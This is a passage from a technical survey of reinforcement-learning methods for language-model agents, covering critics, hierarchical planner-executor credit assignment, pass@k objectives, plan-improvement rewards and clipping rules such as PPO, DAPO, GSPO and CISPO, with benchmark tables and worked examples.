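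Critics for language-model agents have little data to learn from. *ProAct* (2026) points out that large models cannot quickly collect millions of steps of interaction, as the small networks of earlier reinforcement learning could. HiPER's critic, for example, trains on at most 960,000 turns, from 150 updates with 128 attempts each and up to 50 turns per attempt.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, reports that the critic is often the main source of instability in training over many turns. When a crash cut an attempt short, counting the missing part as zero led to faster learning and higher final success than using the critic's prediction, the choice recommended in theory. HiPER's released code for ALFWorld bootstraps when an attempt reaches the turn limit, using the high-level value from the start of the last segment. Counting the rest as zero would also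 be worth testing there, although running out of turns is not the same as a crash.

Many developers have stopped using critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes this to accurate critics being difficult and expensive to train at this scale, but argues that methods without a critic give every token in an attempt the same credit. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic material hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution or the results of other attempts at the same problem. It computes the advantage as the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic is only a baseline and adds no bias. *VETTA* (2026) bootstraps at both the turn and token levels, and reports higher overall success on four benchmarks than other methods with and without critics.

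The critic can be somewhat smaller than the policy. Peng and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic and lost little on ALFWorld (96.1% success instead of 97.4%). Pairing a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter critic lowered success from 95.3% to 87.5%. Nearly all of this drop came from three of the six task types. On tasks that involve fetching two objects, success fell from 91% to 39%.

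### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

WebShop, the other benchmark, is a simulated online store where the agent has up to 15 turns to buy a product that matches a description. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in percent, over three training runs with different random seeds for each of two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

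| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 51.5 ± 2.9 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1 ± 8.2 | 85.4 ± 2.0 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |
| HiPER | 95.3 ± 1.4 | 97.4 ± 1.6 | 71.4 ± 9.0 | 83.3 ± 0.9 |

HiPER has the highest average in every column, although its lead over GiGPO on WebShop with the smaller model is well within the noise. The GiGPO figures and the other baselines' WebShop figures come from the GiGPO paper. HiPER also learned faster. With the larger model, it passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

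These comparisons change two things at once, because the baselines used a prompt that asks for reasoning and an action but no subgoal. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the baselines with HiPER's prompt on ALFWorld, using the smaller model:

| Method | Original prompt | HiPER's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | | 95.3 |

Writing out subgoals accounts for about half of HiPER's lead over both PPO and GiGPO. The remaining 14 points over PPO may not come entirely from the hierarchical advantages, because HiPER also used a different reward. It penalized the agent for every turn on which it kept its subgoal, to stop it from keeping one subgoal for the whole attempt. Without this penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, which is below PPO with the same prompt. With penalties from 0.1 to 0.5, it scored 91% to 95%.

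The ablations don't include PPO with the same penalty, so they can't separate the effects of the advantage estimator and the change in reward. The penalty is large enough to matter, since success earns 10 and keeping a subgoal for 34 turns at the best setting of 0.3 would incur a total penalty of 10.2.

### Subgoals that last one turn

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues reran HiPER with smaller models and found the opposite problem. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average segment lasted 1.7 turns, and on more than half of all turns the agent replaced a subgoal after one turn. Segments this short undermine the estimator as well as the plan. The action advantage in a one-turn segment is a single residual that bootstraps from the critic's prediction, so critic errors affect it as much as they affect an ordinary estimate with $\lambda=0$, whatever $\lambda$ the program uses.

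Success rates don't show whether the program can read the keep-or-switch decisions. In one run, only 1.6% of the outputs ended up in the required format, so the program could read hardly any of these decisions, but the run still reached 81% success in validation.

To discourage switching subgoals too early or too late, STAC subtracts 0.1 from the standardized switching advantage when the agent replaces a subgoal after a single turn or keeps one that has already lasted eight turns. Rewards and critic targets stay the same. Earlier work on options, such as *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), also penalized switching. With STAC, segments lasted 4.0 turns on average, and ALFWorld success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is wide, from 0.2 to 16 points, because each method was run only three times. On WebShop, success rose from 61.4% to 69.3%. The penalty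 for switching too early produced most of the gain.

Following HiPER's convention, these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes all the methods look better. HiPER's WebShop score was 61.4% at its best checkpoint but 56.5% at the end of training.

The two papers correct opposite failures, since one penalizes keeping a subgoal and the other mostly penalizes replacing it. Both report large improvements. The reruns set HiPER's penalty to zero, so they don't show whether STAC would improve on a well-tuned HiPER. Even without the penalty, HiPER beat GRPO (37.5%) and GiGPO (59.1%) on ALFWorld in these reruns, which suggests that the rest of the system gives it an advantage.

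### HiMAC: one plan and no critic

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the critic by returning to a single planning decision. The model writes the complete list of subgoals at the start, then works through it, outputting a special marker to indicate that a subgoal is finished. Plans then need to be compared only once per task, however many subgoals they contain, so group baselines are practical again.

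Training alternates between two phases:

1. The model samples a group of plans, executes each one once, and updates only the plan's tokens, using GRPO advantages within the group.
2. It takes the plan with the highest return, samples a group of executions of it, and updates only the action tokens.

In the planning phase, the executor picks its most probable output instead of sampling. This removes the executor's randomness from the comparison, but the result no longer estimates the plan value. In the two-plan example, the most probable execution of A might fail and B's might succeed, even though A succeeds twice as often under sampling. The gradient would then be $0.1875\times(0-1)=-0.19$ instead of 0.075, and repeating the run would give the same wrong value.

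| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | 95.3 ± 1.4 | 97.4 ± 1.6 | 71.4 ± 9.0 | 83.3 ± 0.9 |
| HiMAC | 89.9 ± 3.4 | 92.1 ± 3.5 | 83.4 ± 1.3 | 84.1 ± 2.9 |

HiPER scores higher on ALFWorld, and HiMAC scores higher on WebShop with the smaller model. This may be because ALFWorld attempts are longer and involve searching for objects, so the agent gains more from revising its plan. But the numbers come from separate papers with different training set-ups. Jin and colleagues report 54.4% for PPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model, while Peng and colleagues report 68.2%. HiMAC also trained for longer on WebShop. It took about 220 iterations to reach 65% with the larger model, while HiPER's runs stopped at 150.

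In HiMAC's ablations with the larger model, updating both levels at once lowered ALFWorld success from 92.1% to 85.3%. Giving each subgoal a fixed number of turns lowered it to 88.2%, and training the executor on a random plan from the group lowered it to 89.7%. The version without a hierarchy scored 77.6%, but its results on both benchmarks are identical to the GRPO baseline's, so it is probably the same run. If so, the comparison changes both the output format and the credit rule, and no run gives GRPO a written plan without separate credit. In HiPER's ablation, a subgoal format alone didn't help GRPO, which makes it more likely that separate credit explains much of HiMAC's gain.

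## Rewarding a plan for something other than average success

All the estimators so far are designed to raise the average reward. That is the wrong target when a system can make many attempts and needs only one success, for example when a model writes 100 candidate proofs and a proof checker picks out any valid one. Some methods also reward a plan for how much better the model does with it than with no plan. Depending on the formula, this either changes what the planner learns or is equivalent to using a different baseline.

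### One success in k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. For a success rate $p$ it is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@$k$ depends on whether the attempts share a plan. If the system runs one plan twice, pass@2 is $1-0.2^2=0.96$ for plan A and $1-0.6^2=0.64$ for plan B, which averages to 0.72 over the planner's choices. If the system writes a new plan for each attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability $J=0.5$ and pass@2 is 0.75. The difference of 0.03 equals the variance of the plan values. Writing a new plan can help when the first was poor, so for any $k$, using new plans does at least as well on average as repeating one.

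For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is the expected maximum of $k$ rewards, or max@k. It can rank plans differently from the mean. A plan that always earns 0.6 has a higher mean than one that earns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, but with eight attempts the riskier plan's expected best reward is 0.83, compared with 0.6 for the steady plan. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), researchers were optimizing the best of several trials, under the name ReMax, before pass@k training of language models began.

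### Estimating pass@k from a few executions

The obvious estimate puts the observed success rate $\hat p$ into the formula. This is biased, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average by the variance. For plan B and four executions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\hat p)^2\big]=0.6^2+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{4}=0.42,$$

so the plug-in estimate averages 0.58 instead of 0.64. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that the plug-in estimate is consistently too low and gives an unbiased alternative. For $c$ successes in $n\ge k$ attempts, it is

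$$\rho(n,c,k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Each group is a fair sample of $k$ independent attempts, so the average over groups is unbiased. The plug-in formula in effect draws with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice.

| Successes in 4 | Probability under plan B | Plug-in pass@2 | Unbiased pass@2 |
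|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.938 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that pass@k has no unbiased estimator when $n<k$, because the average of any function of $n$ pass/fail outcomes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, while pass@k has degree $k$.

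If the planner is meant to maximize pass@k over repeated runs of one plan, the program can use $\rho$ instead of the mean $\hat q$ as the plan's reward and leave the rest of the planner's update unchanged. The plug-in version is risky when some plans run more times than others, because it can give a worse plan a higher average reward. With $k = 2$, a plan with a value of 0.5 that runs twice would receive 0.625 on average, while a worse plan with a value of 0.45 that runs 16 times would receive 0.682.

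### The gradient of a multi-sample objective

When each attempt has its own plan, no single attempt has a pass@k reward, so the program has to divide the credit for the group. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient for any function $f$ of the $k$ rewards. The attempts are independent, so the score of the whole group is the sum of their scores. Let $y_i$ be attempt $i$, including its plan, and let $r_{-i}$ be the list of rewards without $r_i$. Then

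$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(r)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(r)-f(r_{-i})\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on attempt $i$, so it is a valid baseline. If $f$ is the mean, the formula reduces to the leave-one-out estimator RLOO. It also covers majority voting, where $f$ is the reward of the most common answer.

For pass@k, $f$ is the maximum. Removing an attempt changes the maximum only if that attempt scored higher than all the others, so at most one attempt gets any credit. With 0/1 rewards, this happens only when exactly one attempt succeeds, which has probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$. With eight attempts, this probability peaks at 39% when $p=1/8$. At $p=0.5$ it is 3%, so in the other 97% of groups no attempt gets credit.

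Walder and Karkhanis reduce this sparsity by sampling more attempts than $k$ and averaging over every group of $k$. For 0/1 rewards, one of their estimators gives failures no credit and gives each success a credit of

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

With 16 attempts and $k=4$, successes receive credit only if there are at most 13 of them. With $k=16$, the estimator reduces to the hard maximum, and a success receives credit only if every other attempt fails.

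Centering the credits again, as a standard GRPO implementation would, changes the objective. Tang and colleagues tested this variant and call it biased. The centered estimator follows the exact gradient for $k-1$ attempts instead of $k$. A run meant to optimize pass@8 would therefore optimize pass@7, which hardly matters, but a run meant to optimize pass@2 would optimize pass@1, the mean success rate.

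### What training for pass@k changes

The chain rule gives a pass@k gradient of $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$ for one problem, where $p$ is the success rate. This has the same direction as the ordinary gradient, so with 0/1 rewards the best policy for a single problem doesn't change. But the factor $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ changes how much each problem counts. For $k=8$, it is 3.8 at a 10% success rate and less than one millionth at a 90% success rate.

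*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, because of this reweighting, the average pass@k gradient can conflict with the average pass@1 gradient. Suppose an update raises the harder problem's success rate from 10% to 11% and lowers the easier one's from 90% to 85%. Average success falls from 50% to 48%, but average pass@8 rises from 78% to 80%.

The usual argument for pass@k training is that it keeps outputs diverse. That benefit also comes from having more than one problem. Suppose two problems look the same to the planner, and plan C always solves one of them while plan D always solves the other. Every mixture of C and D has an average success rate of 50%, but pass@2 rises from 50% if the planner always writes the same plan to 75% if it writes each plan half the time.

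The table compares training for the mean with training for $k=8$. The results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, come from Tang and colleagues. The results on the MATH benchmark and on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, come from Walder and Karkhanis.

| Test and model | Pass@1: mean | Pass@1: k = 8 | More attempts: mean | More attempts: k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
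| CodeContests, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 20.6 | 39.8 (pass@100) | 51.8 (pass@100) |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 (pass@16) | 48.4 (pass@16) |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 (pass@16) | 44.5 (pass@16) |

The first two rows show the expected trade-off. On the puzzles, training for the mean stalled, while training for $k=8$ improved both measures, probably through better exploration. Setting $k$ to the full group of 16 reached only 6.0% and 10.2% on the puzzles, which is consistent with the sparsity of the hard maximum. Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. It had higher pass@k for every $k$ above 1 than a model trained for the mean throughout, with no loss in pass@1.

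The pass@k gradient doesn't always help. When Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the ordinary gradient did about as well on test-set pass@4. A 70-billion-parameter model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the training problems, which left little for it to learn from the pass@k gradient.

### Between the mean and the maximum

DecompRL tests hundreds of recombined programs per plan. Among so many programs there are usually either no successes or several, so a hard maximum would almost never assign credit. Decugis and colleagues use a softer function:

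$$f_\beta(r)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A large $\beta$ gives the mean and a $\beta$ near zero gives the maximum. For 0/1 rewards with an observed success rate $\hat p$, it becomes

$$F_\beta(\hat p)=\beta\log\big(1+\hat p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big).$$

At $\beta=0.07$, the setting for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one success in 512 programs gives a reward of 0.56, and each tenfold increase in the success rate adds about 0.16. The first success therefore adds the most, but later ones still raise the reward.

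Decugis and colleagues state that the expected objective for a problem equals $F_\beta(p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate. This is exact only if $F_\beta$ is linear. With a finite sample, the objective has the same kind of bias as plug-in pass@k. At $\beta=0.3$, plan B has $F_\beta(0.4)=0.741$, but the objective averages 0.656 when computed from four executions and 0.728 when computed from 16. The gap can be much larger for hard problems. At $\beta=0.07$ and a success rate of one in a thousand, $F_\beta(p)$ is 0.52, but the objective averages 0.23 when computed from 512 independent programs, because 60% of such samples contain no success.

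The gradient estimator is unbiased for the finite-sample objective, not for $F_\beta(p)$. With independent attempts, a higher success rate always raises the finite-sample objective, so the best policy for a single problem is still the same. However, the weights that Decugis and colleagues derive for problems of different difficulty are only approximate. DecompRL's programs also share functions and plans, so their rewards are correlated, and the expected objective depends on both how common successes are and how they cluster. For the same reason, pass@2 was 0.72 with a shared plan and 0.75 with new ones.

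In an ablation, replacing the soft maximum with a weighted average of the rewards eventually made the reward collapse. The paper is inconsistent about whether a lower $\beta$ speeds up or delays the loss of functions from plans during training. One baseline used the soft maximum with complete programs and no recombination. With 500,000 tokens per problem, it solved 46% of the LiveCodeBench problems, the same as pass@8 training and two percentage points more than GRPO. The soft maximum therefore seems to help a little even without recombination.

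### Averages inside a logarithm

When the reward is the likelihood of a reference answer $y^*$, a common objective is the logarithm of its average over plans, $\log\mathbb{E}_z[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)]$. Samples can't give an unbiased estimate of it, because the average is inside the logarithm. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang and colleagues maximize a lower bound instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(y^*\mid x,z_i)\Big]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

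The bound gets tighter as $n$ grows. If the reference answer had probability 0.8 under plan A and 0.4 under plan B, the target would be $\log0.5=-0.693$. The bound would be −0.743 with one sampled plan, −0.721 with two and −0.708 with four.

The single-plan version strongly penalizes occasional very bad plans. Suppose one planner's plans give the answer a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and $10^{-12}$ otherwise, while a second planner's always give it 0.1. The first planner has the higher average probability (0.81), but its bound is −2.86, compared with −2.30 for the second. Averaging over several plans before taking the logarithm softens this penalty.

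The gradient again has a plan term and an execution term. Each plan's credit is the log-average minus the log-average without that plan, and the execution term makes $y^*$ more probable, mostly under the plans that already favor it. The implementation divides the credits by their standard deviation and clips them to between −1 and 1, so its updates only roughly follow the gradient of the bound. On MATH, the four-plan version had about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an answer checker and did better than the single-plan version.

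### Improvement over having no plan

Rewarding a plan only for its improvement over $q_0$, the executor's success rate without a plan, leaves the planner's average gradient unchanged. The motivation for this reward is that a capable executor may succeed however poor the plan is. But $q_0$ doesn't depend on the plan, so subtracting it only adds a baseline. The same holds if the program estimates $q_0$ from separate runs, and if all the plans in a group share that estimate, it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. $q_0$ is also a mediocre baseline. With $q_0=0.3$, the planner's single-sample variance in the two-plan example is 0.064, compared with 0.041 for the mean reward, which needs no extra runs.

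TraceLift, the method of Han and colleagues, multiplies the improvement by a quality score $m(z)$ between 0 and 1. A separate model reads the plan and assigns the score. It learned to do so from 6,000 groups of reasoning texts, each with a good text and several deliberately flawed versions. The average reward for a plan is

$$R(z)=\tfrac12\,q(z)+\tfrac12\,m(z)\,\big(q(z)-q_0\big).$$

$q_0$ no longer cancels, because its coefficient $m(z)$ differs between plans. Take one plan with a value of 0.6 and a quality score of 0.2, and another with a value of 0.5 and a score of 0.9. If $q_0=0.2$, their rewards are 0.34 and 0.385, so training favors the less successful plan. If $q_0=0.5$, their rewards are 0.31 and 0.25, and the order reverses. This reward can't reverse the order of plans A and B, because A's advantage in success is too large.

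When plans lower the executor's success rate, the product can give a higher reward to the plan with the lower quality score. Suppose the executor succeeds 90% of the time without a plan and 50% of the time with either of two plans. A plan with a quality score of 0.9 then receives a reward of 0.07, and one with a score of 0.1 receives 0.23.

Han and colleagues trained planners from three model families and compared TraceLift with a reward for execution success alone. TraceLift scored higher on all eight benchmarks for every family. The average gains were 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics. The ablation on code, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, separates the parts of the reward:

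| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 50.5 |
| Execution success only | 52.3 |
| Success plus quality score | 51.6 |
| Quality score times improvement only | 52.7 |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.9 |

Adding the quality score directly to the reward produced a worse planner than rewarding success alone. Multiplying the score by the improvement avoids this, because a well-written plan that brings no improvement earns no bonus. Part of TraceLift's gain may come from lower noise, since it uses at least three executions per plan and the success-only reward uses one. Lower noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because TraceLift with a single comparison per plan also beat the success-only reward.

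### Rewarding a gain for two executors

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, train a planner called EAGLET for household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Two frozen executors try each task with and without the plan. One is Llama 3.1 8B, and the other is the same model after reinforcement learning on such tasks. For each executor, the plan earns

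$$\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{plan}}>r_{\text{none}}\big]\times(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the plan improved the result and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of steps without the plan and $m$ the number with it. The planner's reward is the sum over both executors plus a point for correct formatting.

Unlike subtraction, this comparison changes the objective. If we leave out the step factor and success is all or nothing, a plan earns a point when the executor succeeds with it and fails without it. For independent runs, this has probability $(1-q_0)\,q(z)$. With one executor, this still ranks plans by success rate but gives more weight to tasks that the executor often fails without a plan. With two executors, the one that fails more often without a plan gets more weight. If they succeed 90% and 30% of the time without a plan, their weights are 0.1 and 0.7.

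With graded rewards, the comparison can rank plans differently from their average reward, because it ignores the size of the gain. If the executor always earns 0.5 without a plan, a plan that always earns 0.6 scores 1. A plan that earns 1.0 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise scores only 0.9, even though its average reward is much higher.

The step factor can outweigh success too. Si and colleagues use $\alpha=0.2$. Suppose a failed attempt without a plan lasts 30 steps. A plan that leads to success in 10 steps earns a reward of $1.2^{20}\approx38$, and one that takes 15 steps earns about 15. A plan that works half the time in 10 steps therefore has a higher average reward than one that always works in 15. The results were not very sensitive to $\alpha$. With GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, the average score was 83.2 without the step factor, 84.0 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 82.9 at $\alpha=1$.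 GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have limited the effect of very large rewards.

In the same setting, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan and 79.6 with plans from a planner that had only imitated good examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 81.5 when the reward was one executor's plain completion rate, and to 84.0 with the gain reward. These two rewards differ in the threshold, the step factor and the number of executors. Without the step factor, the gain reward gave 83.2, which suggests that the threshold and the number of executors account for most of the difference.

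The planner also helped executors it had never trained with. Its plans raised GPT-5's average score across the three benchmarks from 84.5 to 88.1 and GPT-4.1's from 75.5 to 82.2. Training with two executors of different ability may have made the plans less specific to either one, although both came from the same base model.

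## Keeping updates stable: reused samples, clipping and penalties

The derivations so far assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice they nearly always come from a slightly different one, and correcting for the difference adds noise that can destabilize training.

### Where the difference comes from

Generating text takes most of the training time, so programs usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the remaining samples come from an older version of the policy. Peng and colleagues collect 128 attempts of up to 50 turns each and use mini-batches of 256. If each item in a mini-batch is one turn, a batch can supply up to 25 updates.

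Many systems also generate and train at the same time. Decugis and colleagues used 72 GPUs to write samples and 8 to update the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two such schedules on mathematics problems. In one, the trainers work through a large finished batch in up to eight updates. In the other, PipelineRL, the generators receive new parameters after every update and continue half-written texts with them. PipelineRL reached a similar final performance with much less computation and worked equally well when the trainers could run four or eight updates ahead.

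With PipelineRL, a plan can come from older parameters than its execution. No single old model then generated the whole attempt, so the program has to store each token's log-probability when it samples the token.

The third cause is numerical. Sampling and training usually run on different software, and the two programs add up numbers in different orders. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that the order slightly changes the result in finite-precision arithmetic. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters.

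### The importance ratio

Write $\mu$ for the policy that generated a sample and $\pi$ for the current one. Weighting each sample by $\pi/\mu$ turns an average over $\mu$'s samples into an average over $\pi$'s. For a plan and its execution, the weight is a product:

$$\rho=\rho_z\,\rho_y,\qquad \rho_z=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{\mu(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})},\qquad \rho_y=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}.$$

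Text from a search engine has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

In the two-plan example, suppose the planner drew its samples at $p=0.25$ and an update has since raised $p$ to 0.30. The ratio is 1.2 for plan A and 0.93 for plan B. Weighting by these ratios gives an average gradient of 0.084, which is correct for the new policy. Without the ratios or a baseline, the average is 0.050. Subtracting a baseline without the ratios would change this average, because the new policy's score doesn't average to zero over the old policy's samples.

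If the current policy makes every token 1% more probable, the ratio is $1.01^{50}\approx1.6$ for a 50-token plan and $1.01^{500}\approx145$ for a 500-token execution. This is an extreme case, because all the differences have the same sign. If the signs are random, the differences mostly cancel, and the execution's ratio typically stays between 0.8 and 1.25.

If the token ratios instead vary randomly by about 10%, with independent, normal logarithms of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared ratio over $T$ tokens is $e^{0.01T}$. This is 1.6 for the plan and 148 for the execution, so 148 old executions are worth roughly one new one.

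Each term of the gradient can omit one ratio from the product. The plan term can use only $\rho_z$, but it then uses each plan's value under the old executor. If the execution term uses only $\rho_y$, the executor is trained on the old planner's distribution of plans. Both errors are small when the samples are only a few updates old, and baselines still add no bias to either term. With a frozen executor, $\rho_y$ is exactly 1, so omitting it from the plan term causes no error.

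### PPO and DAPO clipping

Most training code gives each token only its own ratio $\rho_t$. This corrects for the choice of that token but not for the changed probability of the text before it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes the token ratio as an inaccurate approximation that makes training unstable when samples are far out of date.

PPO then limits how far one batch can move a token. For an advantage $A$, it maximizes

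$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_-,\,1+\epsilon_+)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Inside the range, the gradient is $\rho_tA$ times the score. *HTPO* (2026) explains that a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon_+$, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon_-$. Clipping therefore biases the gradient toward keeping the policy near the sampling policy. On the first update from a new batch, all the ratios are 1, apart from numerical differences, so clipping has almost no effect.

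PPO uses the same limit in both directions, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives 0.2 as the usual value for GRPO. With that limit, a token with a probability of 75% can rise to 90% before clipping stops it, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, so rare tokens can rise slightly further. According to *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), the purpose is to encourage exploration.

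Limiting the change in each token's probability constrains a whole plan only weakly. With a 20% limit, if each of 50 tokens becomes 20% more probable, the plan becomes about 9,100 times as probable without any token crossing its limit. Peng and colleagues' formulas instead clip one ratio for the keep-or-switch decision, one for the subgoal and one for the action. A ten-token subgoal then reaches a 20% limit when each token's probability has risen by only 1.8%.

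### One ratio for a whole text

GSPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, also clips whole texts, but it takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. *SPS* (2026) writes it as

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

This doesn't explode with length. If every token's probability rises by 1%, $s$ is 1.01 for any number of tokens. But using $s$ introduces bias, because it is no longer the weight that corrects the average. It instead measures how far a text has drifted. Its clipping limits are also far tighter, and *CE-GPPO* lists them as 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1.

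If a single GSPO ratio covers both the plan and the execution, the longer part largely determines whether the attempt is clipped. Suppose the probabilities of the 50 plan tokens haven't changed and the 500 execution tokens have each become 0.05% more probable. The joint ratio is 1.00045, which is over the limit, so clipping removes a successful attempt from the update, including its plan tokens, which were still valid to train on.

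Separate ratios avoid this but need separate limits. Averages over fewer tokens are noisier, so if token changes are independent, the average log-ratio of a 50-token plan varies about 3.2 times as widely as that of a 500-token execution. With the same limit, the program would clip plans much more often. *CAPO* (2026), a method for agents whose actions differ in length, divides the sum of the centered log-ratios by the square root of the length rather than the length, which makes the clipped share more consistent across actions. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) clips token ratios and whole-text ratios in separate ranges before combining them, because a shared range would be too tight for one kind or too loose for the other.

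### Keeping every token's gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) blamed clipping for GRPO's failure to develop long reasoning in early experiments, because it removed low-probability tokens from the update. Its replacement, CISPO, caps the weight and keeps the token:

$$\operatorname{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,c)\big)\,A\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here sg is the `stop_gradient` function and $c$ is the cap. The table shows the weight on a token's score under PPO with limits of 0.2 and CISPO with a cap of 1.2:

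| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped weight | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

PPO doesn't limit the weight in the second row, so a failed sample with a ratio of 10 would count ten times. CISPO does limit it, but doesn't stop updates in the first and last rows, where the policy has already moved in the direction of the advantage. CISPO's bias comes from underweighting tokens that have become much more probable. *ARLArena* (2026) adds that CISPO treats each token separately and does nothing to keep a whole text coherent.

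### What the comparisons show

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest comparison, training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate to estimate where it would level off. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO's or CISPO's raised that level by a large margin. CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training, and some GSPO runs diverged.

CISPO's advantage mostly disappeared in the complete recipe, where switching back to DAPO changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 error margin and only slowed learning. CISPO's results also depended much less on the exact clipping threshold, which is a stronger reason to prefer it. A careful search might find a DAPO setting that does as well, but having both a planner and an executor would double the number of thresholds to search.

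*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts the clipping range to each group, favoring correct answers when they are scarce. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 17.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.2% using GSPO with asymmetric limits. The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks, and accuracy fell on one of them.

None of these comparisons used a two-level policy. Khatri and colleagues' model does write its reasoning before its solution, but the loss treats both as one text. The systems that do separate the levels each chose one rule:

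| System | What the rule trains | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| HiPER (Peng and colleagues) | One model for both levels | PPO, a ratio for each kind of decision |
| DecompRL (Decugis and colleagues) | One level at a time | PPO without a critic |
| RLAD (Qu and colleagues) | The solver; the planner learns offline | DAPO, limits of 0.2 and 0.5 |
| *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026), on robots | The executor; the planner is frozen | PPO with separate lower and upper limits |

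Their results show that training can succeed with PPO-style clipping, but not whether another rule would have done better.

### Correcting for the sampling software

The numerical difference is corrected with a separate ratio $\kappa$, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's at the same parameters. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at $C$, using $\min(\kappa,C)$. Masked importance sampling uses $\kappa$ up to a limit and sets the weight to zero beyond it. Both accept some bias in the gradient estimate to avoid rare, enormous weights.

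*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested such corrections against VeXact, a system in which the two sets of probabilities agree. Combining token truncation with rejection of whole texts gave results close to VeXact's. Truncation addresses single badly mismatched tokens, which can distort their own updates, while rejection addresses small differences that can add up over a long text.

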